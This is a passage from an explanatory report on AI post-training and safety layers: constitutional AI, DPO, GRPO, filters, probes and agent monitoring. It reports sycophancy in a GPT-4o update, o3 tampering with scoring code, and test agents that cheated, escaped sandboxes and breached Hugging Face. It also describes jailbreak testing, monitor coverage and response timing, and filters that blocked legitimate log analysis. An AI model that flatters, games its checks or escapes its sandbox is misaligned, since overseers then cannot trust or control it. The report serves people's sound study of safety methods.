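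The method starts with a model that has learned only to be helpful. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The team then prompts the model to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. The new version advises against the hack because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The model criticises and rewrites its answer four times for each prompt, with a randomly chosen principle each time. Anthropic then fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

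In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model estimates the probability that each one better fits a principle. The reward model is trained on these probabilities, so if answer A gets 80%, its target is 0.8 rather than 1. Anthropic combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained one reward model on all of them, and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

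Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than the one trained entirely on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new model, because Anthropic told crowdworkers in the new tests to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, and the people who provided the earlier training labels had no such instruction. Part of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions, which would also have helped human labellers.

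Even so, written principles make such a correction much cheaper. Anthropic can rewrite a sentence and have the feedback model label everything again, while a company that relies on human labels has to pay people to redo the labelling.

Google researchers later extended AI feedback to summarising and helpfulness, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that human evaluators had no significant preference in those two areas between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback. They rated the models trained on AI feedback higher on harmlessness.

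The same paper repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. People disagree, but their mistakes partly cancel out over many labels. A feedback model is consistent, so if it wrongly rates formal answers higher, more labels from it will repeat the mistake. Some developers have combined the two sources after finding that AI feedback alone sometimes made answers less correct.

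Bai and colleagues also hoped that a short constitution would make training easier to understand, since nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out their combined effect. The constitution does show readers what the developer intended. But the feedback model still has to interpret each principle, and they found that using more principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. They had chosen their 16 principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and recommended that a wider group of people develop future ones.

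OpenAI later used written rules more directly, in a method it calls deliberative alignment. It trains reasoning models on the content of its safety policies so that they can work through the relevant policy in their chain of thought before answering. The policies also serve as a standard for scoring the models' answers.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF was awkward to run because developers had to train a reward model and then have the main model write new answers throughout reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

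It starts from the RLHF objective, reward minus the drift penalty. Researchers already knew the ideal solution to that objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each answer and increases it more when the reward is higher. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, so the formula isn't much use by itself. But it can be rearranged to give the reward:

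$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same $Z(x)$, which cancels. This leaves a loss that contains only the model in training and the starting model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

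The two models are identical at the start of training, so the expression in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the strongest effect on the next update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

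In the DPO paper's experiments, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the experiments didn't show whether DPO would do as well on much larger ones, such as the biggest InstructGPT model. DPO is also limited by design because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. If the model starts to write a new kind of bad answer during training, nothing scores it.

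Some developers who replaced reinforcement learning with DPO still used a reward model to filter answers. In 2024, Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, Meta used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, fine-tuned Llama 3 on the chosen answers, and then trained it with DPO.

### Verifiable rewards and group comparisons

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer, so the developer doesn't need anyone's preferences. For example, a short program can check whether two numbers have a sum of 10 and a product of 21. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a check in place of a learned reward model. It works for mathematics with known answers and for code with tests, but not for a request to make a letter of condolence sound warmer.

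The usual algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. PPO needs a critic, a second network that estimates the model's expected score so that the algorithm can tell whether the actual score is better. The critic is typically as large as the model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. GRPO replaces the critic by having the model answer the same prompt several times and comparing each score with the group's average. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), says this cuts the number of model copies in memory from three to two.

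For an answer with score $r_i$ in a group of $G$ answers, *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the advantage, which measures how much better the answer is than the rest of its group, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers the question about sums and products four times, and the checker gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

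| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 and 6 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |

The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the first and last answers, including their chains of thought, and lowers it for the tokens in the other two. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantages depend on how a developer computes the standard deviation. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ gives a standard deviation of 0.577 here, which makes them ±0.87.

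To keep one group from changing the model too much, GRPO limits each update in the same way as PPO. If $\rho_i$ is the answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, the algorithm maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, there is nothing more to gain once a correct answer has become 20% more likely or a wrong one 20% less likely.

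The size of the advantage also depends on how hard the model finds the question. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so a rare success has more influence. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to collect answers with non-zero advantages and update the model only when there are enough of them. Developers therefore need questions that the model can solve only some of the time.

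GRPO and verifiable rewards are often used together, but either can work without the other. For example, GRPO can compare scores from a learned reward model. DeepSeek says GRPO brought V3 closer to human preferences and improved its benchmark results.

### What developers combine now

Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who worked together on post-training at the research institute Ai2, compared published methods from 2022 onwards. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), they conclude that post-training changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. The table is based on their notes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*.

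| Model | Date | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Supervised fine-tuning, then repeated RLHF with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of filtering, supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, verifiable rewards |
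| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Brief fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, fine-tuning on filtered answers, more reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent work and general behaviour |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | At least ten specialist models, combined into one |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Three specialist runs of reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on their reasoning, a final run |

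By 2024, developers relied less on answers written by people. Apple, Meta and Nvidia had all settled on synthetic data, repeated rounds of training, human preference labels and heavy filtering, according to Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training*. DeepSeek-R1 then made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the main part of post-training. DPO disappeared from most leading recipes at about the same time.

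The newest change is to train specialist models and then combine their skills in one model. Training a single model on mathematics, coding and agent work at once can improve one skill at the expense of another, so Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash used about six specialist teachers, including ones for code, mathematics and safety. The final model, called the student, writes an answer, and the teacher for that subject gives a probability for each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This can lower the probability of the particular step where a proof went wrong, whereas a verifiable reward only marks the final answer as wrong.

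Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model with more than ten teachers, in two rounds. It found that teachers with very different training didn't combine well, perhaps because the student's answers were unlike what some of them had been trained on. Not every developer merges specialists this way. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that kept improving the model over long runs, and Lambert and Timbers consider its method closer to DeepSeek-R1's.

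Some developers still train on human preferences. Lambert guesses that leading developers keep some preference data but use much more synthetic data, and he notes that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Nvidia included a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super and reported large gains from it. Timbers suspects that developers dropped some older methods because of fashion rather than careful testing. If he's right, the absence of RLHF or DPO from a recent recipe is weak evidence that they no longer help.

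Developers who release everything, including their training data, tend to use simpler methods. Ai2's OLMo 3 kept the three stages of Tülu 3 while companies were training many specialist models. Lambert attributes this difference largely to the size of the organisation, since a company with enough people can have a separate team work on each specialist model. OLMo 3 still used DPO, with preference pairs that didn't need human raters. Ai2 paired answers from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and counted the larger model's answer as better. Lambert thinks DPO is still a cheap way to improve a model that has learned mostly from other models' answers.

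Much less is known about closed models. Lambert and Timbers believe that closed developers used many stages of RLHF in 2024, but they can't see the current methods. The foreword to Lambert's textbook describes how a technique can become standard at a few companies but get only a paragraph in a paper, so that another team spends months reproducing it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions reinforcement learning but doesn't give the order of the stages or the mix of human and automatic feedback. The public evidence therefore supports calling feedback training the default across the industry, but specialist merging only a common choice among open-weight developers.

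### Flattery and flawed scoring

The main objection to feedback training is that it rewards whatever gets a high score, even when that isn't true or useful. A model can learn to tell people what they want to hear (sycophancy) or to score well without doing the task properly (reward hacking).

GRPO can magnify a small flaw in a reward model. Suppose a learned reward model scores four equally accurate answers, and gives 0.8 to the two that compliment the user and 0.7 to the two that don't. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in the earlier example. When nothing else separates the answers, dividing by the standard deviation makes a slight preference for compliments affect training as much as a strong one would.

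InstructGPT already had a fault of this kind. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors that might matter. OpenAI had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to reward hedging in general. InstructGPT also offered several theories when a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The team blamed a shortage of training prompts with false premises, so agreement that looks like sycophancy can have another cause.

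Replacing people with written rules doesn't solve the problem. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it became too harsh with some users and began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The principles were meant to produce harmless answers, but the model had learned wording that the reward model scored highly in almost any context.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too eager to flatter and agree with users. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and the update did well in trials with users. OpenAI promised to add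 such tests and to treat problems with behaviour as a reason to delay a release.

A model can't earn a verifiable reward through flattery, because a program rather than a person scores its answer. But the model can still exploit gaps in the check. If a coding task has only three tests, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass without solving the problem. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with or exploited scoring code in some of METR's tests. In one attempt, o3 found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned it.

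The training formula can also be flawed. *OR Else* describes research that found a bias towards longer answers in standard GRPO. DeepSeek's original version averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 100-token one. A model can therefore reduce its penalty by making its wrong answers longer. The researchers proposed a corrected formula that uses tokens more efficiently.

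Developers have several other remedies. The drift penalty limits how far a model can change to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and found that using all 16 made the reward model more robust than using one. It also limited the feedback model's confidence to between 40% and 60% when it reasoned before choosing, because more extreme labels led to more extreme answers. Some teams write prompts to provoke a known fault and train on them, as Ouyang and colleagues recommended for hedging and false premises.

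These measures work best once someone has noticed a fault and can describe it. They are less useful when raters and users like the faulty behaviour, as they did in the trials of GPT-4o. Better scoring also doesn't determine whose approval should count. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, even if they would rather spend their time elsewhere.

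## Which safety layers are now common, and what do they cost?

Feedback training teaches a model to refuse many harmful requests, but some still get through. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore add safety layers around the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have well-established filters on requests and answers, but OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents to all its riskiest work only after a serious incident in July 2026.

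### The checks on one request

Suppose a security engineer asks an AI agent to search her company's server logs for signs of a break-in. Up to six kinds of check can apply to her request.

A request filter, often a smaller language model trained as a classifier, examines the text before the main model answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes systems that keep potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks from reaching the company's models. A filter like this could flag the engineer's request by mistake because her logs may contain an intruder's commands.

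The next check is the model's training to refuse risky requests. OpenAI's Astra refuses a wider range of them when an account has been flagged as potentially high-risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

An answer filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. A probe does a similar job using the model's activations instead of the text. Anthropic and OpenAI describe using probes or similar classifiers, and Google DeepMind has published research on probes for its Gemini models.

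An action monitor follows what an agent does with its tools. It should raise an alert if the engineer's agent moved from her logs to testing another company's servers for weaknesses. OpenAI's monitors also read the agent's chain of thought. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring actions and final answers alone in almost every setting OpenAI studied. This method depends on the reasoning staying readable. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before they run.

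Account-level review looks for patterns across a user's conversations. OpenAI searches for misuse offline and gives its monitors more context about high-risk users. It also limits Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers and plans to give wider access to people doing defensive work.

OpenAI documents all six kinds of check. Anthropic has published detailed test results for its filters and probes. Less detail is available about other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* lists Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and Meta's provisions on loss of control among the industry's constructive efforts, but its reviewers judged such efforts inadequate. Outsiders also can't learn from a commitment to monitor how often the monitor runs or how many mistakes it makes.

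### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic had already used written principles to train its assistant. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), it used them to train separate filters. The filters' rules, or constitution, list permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as ways to acquire controlled chemicals.

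A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote example requests and answers for each category. Anthropic then translated and rephrased them, added simulated jailbreaks and mixed in harmless text from contractors. It trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop the answer before the user sees all of it.

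In the main test, a competition, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get a model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions.

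The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. Nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success was due to an error in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers.

However, that prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then trained classifiers that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons, and tested them automatically. The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In the 2025 results, therefore, the system that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks was not the one with the tolerable refusal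 rate.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter detects 95% of harmful requests but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. For 10 million requests, the numbers are:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged requests | 95 | about 10,000 |

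Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 flagged requests are harmful, or 0.94%. In general, if $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Even a filter that caught every harmful request would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 0.99%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%. The share is also much higher where harmful requests are more common. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, almost half of all flags would be correct. This is one reason to apply stricter checks to accounts that already look suspicious.

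If the filter blocked everything it flagged, it would block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. Having people review the flagged requests instead would take more than 800 hours, at five minutes per request.

A cascade reduces the problem by sending whatever the first check flags to a second, more accurate check that takes more compute. Suppose the second check detects 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests, so nearly half its flags are correct. The second check examines only 0.1% of all traffic.

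In this example the cascade misses 10 of the 100 harmful requests, whereas the first check alone missed 5. Developers can reduce the number of misses by making the first check more sensitive, since a false alarm at that stage uses only a little extra computation. The calculation also assumes that the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless request that the first check flagged than any other harmless request. That is optimistic, because harmless logs full of attack commands may trigger both.

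A flag doesn't always lead to a refusal. When OpenAI's monitor pauses an action in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review it, though a task running through the developer interface stops. Anthropic can move a flagged conversation from its Fable model to a weaker one (Watts and Sokol, 2026, *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*).

### How the classifiers became cheaper

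*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt its system in several steps. Anthropic first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together, because an answer such as "about twice as much, for ten minutes" is impossible to judge without the question. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older design because a larger model now had to read every answer.

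They then built a cascade. If the first check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ of traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

Anthropic's first check used about a third as much computation as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. If the second check uses 1 unit each time it runs, the two checks together average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first check accounts for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from it. The cascade used less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computation, though newer models and faster software also contributed to the reduction.

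#### A probe as the first check

The last step was to replace the first classifier with a linear probe. The main model has already computed its activations in order to write the answer, so the probe only has to multiply them by learned weights and add up the results. If $a_t$ contains the activations from every layer at token $t$, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top}a_t + b)$$

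where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A simple probe reacts too strongly to single words, so during training Anthropic averages the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens before converting the result into a probability. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. The token scoring 8 would have given 99.97% on its own.

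Anthropic also changed how training penalises the probe's mistakes. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless chemistry question, but only one later turns to weapons. Each training label applies to the whole conversation, so ordinary training would push the probe's harm score towards 50% on the shared opening. Anthropic's version gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe can then give the opening a low score, while training still heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

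The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the model, and had not used any of these people's work to train classifiers. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This was almost as good as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, so its errors disproportionately affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about chemistry or biology.

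#### Results for the four systems

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines their scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The table compares this system with the earlier versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

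| System | Computation compared with older design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the best-supported result. The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' computation, not of the computation used by the model they protect. If the older design added about 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, as the 2025 classifiers did, the new one would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic has changed both the classifiers and the models they guard.

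The evidence that the final system is harder to attack is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between some tests. Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

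How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and the cascade without a probe refused fewer than the final system. At 0.05%, the system flags 50 of every 100,000 requests. If only one in 100,000 is harmful, at least 49 of those 50 are false alarms.

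Probes have limits outside their training conditions. In their comparison of monitoring methods, Watts and Sokol cite Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) as evidence that probes detect well-anticipated misbehaviour effectively but may not work on unfamiliar material. Anthropic's analysis of its probe on recorded attacks covered at most 20,000 tokens of each exchange, so it provides little evidence about agents that process hundreds of thousands.

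### Monitoring agents costs more

An agent can do damage through a series of steps that each look ordinary. To detect this, a monitor may have to read the agent's reasoning and the full record of its actions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring cascade. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to a series of increasingly expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events. They look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to disable safeguards.

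OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it monitors. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 3.5%, which is a share of the computation used by an older filter. The systems also do different jobs, since Anthropic's classifiers look for one kind of content and OpenAI's monitors have to assess whether an agent's behaviour was authorised.

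OpenAI's total spending on monitoring is unknown. A spokesperson said that the 20% figure reflects internal research and that OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company didn't say what share of its computing it monitors. It has since added monitoring to customers' use of Astra, so the 20% figure may no longer apply.

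Watts and Sokol point out that developers often save money by checking an agent's reasoning afterwards instead of making the agent wait. This also keeps the product fast, but the agent may already have acted by the time the monitor raises an alert.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, but they gained access to the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the main model involved was an internal research model. Many of its agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere.

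OpenAI already had monitors reading models' chains of thought during many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not during these evaluations. SecurityBrief New Zealand had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside OpenAI's monitoring, but that figure referred to internal coding agents, not security tests.

OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the tests to measure what the models could do without them. This was reasonable for filters, since blocked answers would have spoiled the measurement. But a monitor that only alerts staff could have run without interfering.

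OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Davies and Bearman (2026) say more cautiously in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that monitoring "would likely have caught" the activity. The caution is sensible because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so its claim doesn't establish how well the monitors available in early July would have worked.

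Other safeguards were missing too. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software, models attacked surrounding systems less than a hundredth as often as they did without them. The company also ran its auto-review model on some records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

But more monitoring would not have been enough unless someone acted on it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that a security tool also raised an alert on 27 June. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July and rebuilt the affected system, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant the earlier activity was. OpenAI then resumed the tests and did not link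 its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

Safety filters can also block legitimate security work. When Hugging Face's security team asked Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models to analyse the attack logs, filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own hardware.

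### OpenAI's monitoring since July

After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring for more of its work. The new rules for training and testing apply to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Activity | Before the incident | Requirement or coverage since |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Many of the largest runs | All runs |
| Evaluations with tools | Not those involved in the incident | All evaluations |
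| Other internal use of Astra with tools | Astra was still in development | All use, required since 7 August |
| Customers' use of Astra with tools | Astra was not yet available | All use, from the launch in September |

OpenAI's broader goal is to monitor every workload that connects a model to tools, and in late August it was still extending its monitoring to do so. All these figures come from the company, and a requirement to monitor is weaker evidence than a measurement of the share of activity that monitors examined.

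OpenAI also aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A dangerous agent could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. That would have been fast enough in July, if OpenAI is right that it would have had more than a day's warning, but it might be too slow for an agent that already had the access it needed.

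When OpenAI published its technical report, it was still building the promised tools to stop evaluations across all its systems and to shut them down automatically if staff didn't respond. For customers using Astra, it already has classifiers that automatically stop potentially unauthorised actions. OpenAI warns that these may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

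### Why open-weight models can lose their safeguards

Most safety layers are separate programs, so they work only if whoever runs the model also runs them. When a company offers a model through its own service, every request passes through computers it controls. When someone downloads an open-weight model, they control the computer and can leave out the filters and monitors. The developer can't review accounts either, because running a downloaded model doesn't require an account.

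Probes have the same limitation, even though they read the model's internal state. A developer can publish a probe alongside the model, but the user decides whether to run it and what happens when it detects something.

Trained refusals are harder to leave out because they are part of the model's parameters. But anyone with those parameters can train the model further and change how it responds. Post-training can take little compute compared with training the original model, as it did for InstructGPT, so compute may not be much of a barrier to changing a model's behaviour. The developer also can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

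A company that hosts an open-weight model can add safety layers to protect its service against misuse, but these don't affect other copies of the model. Control over the model also has legitimate uses, as Hugging Face's security team found. But the risk grows as open-weight models improve, and OpenAI expects some of them to match its own models' hacking abilities soon.

Removing dangerous knowledge before release would be a more durable safeguard. Watts and Sokol propose training separate parts of a model on subjects such as virology and cyberattacks. A developer could leave those parts out of the public version, and users would have to teach the model the missing skills. The dangerous knowledge would need to stay in its assigned parts, but some might leak into the rest of the model, or the model might reconstruct it from harmless subjects. Watts and Sokol haven't tested their design, but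 they cite related methods that have kept such knowledge separate in small models, one of them with a penalty of about 6%.

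## What makes developers pay for safety methods that cost them something?

Safety methods take money or engineering effort, or make models slower or less capable. Researchers call the total burden the safety tax, or alignment tax. Developers willingly accepted it for RLHF because the method also made InstructGPT a better product. When customers don't notice a method, developers need another reason to use it, such as a legal requirement or the threat of a lawsuit.

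### What the safety tax consists of

The easiest cost to measure is computation, for extra training and for checks on requests and actions. A safety method can also make the model worse at tasks people pay for. While a finished model waits for tests, the developer loses sales and possibly its lead. Filters drive some customers away, as when Hugging Face's security team took its attack logs to a Chinese model. Engineers also have to build and test each method, and keep it working as models change.

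Some of these costs grow with use and others don't. Suppose a monitor adds 20% to a company's computing bill and takes $3 million of engineering work to set up. A company that spends $120 million a year on computing pays $27 million for the monitor in the first year, or 22.5% of its computing bill. A company that spends $12 million pays $5.4 million, or 45%. The smaller company therefore pays twice as much relative to its computing bill, unless it can buy a ready-made monitor or copy published code.

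Developers can also accept more of one drawback to reduce another. Adding a second classifier, for instance, takes more computation but turns away fewer legitimate users. Measuring only computation can make a method seem efficient even when it turns away legitimate users.

### A method that fits existing training

Alignment pretraining is designed to have a low alignment tax. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model learns how an AI behaves partly from the text about AI in its training data, including science fiction and research on deceptive models. If so, developers could improve the model's behaviour by changing that text.

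Researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AIs in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they considered a harmful action and rejected it.

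The team then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles. No documents covered the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so these tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

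| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, which is convenient for developers because they can leave the rest of their data unchanged. The benefit also persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

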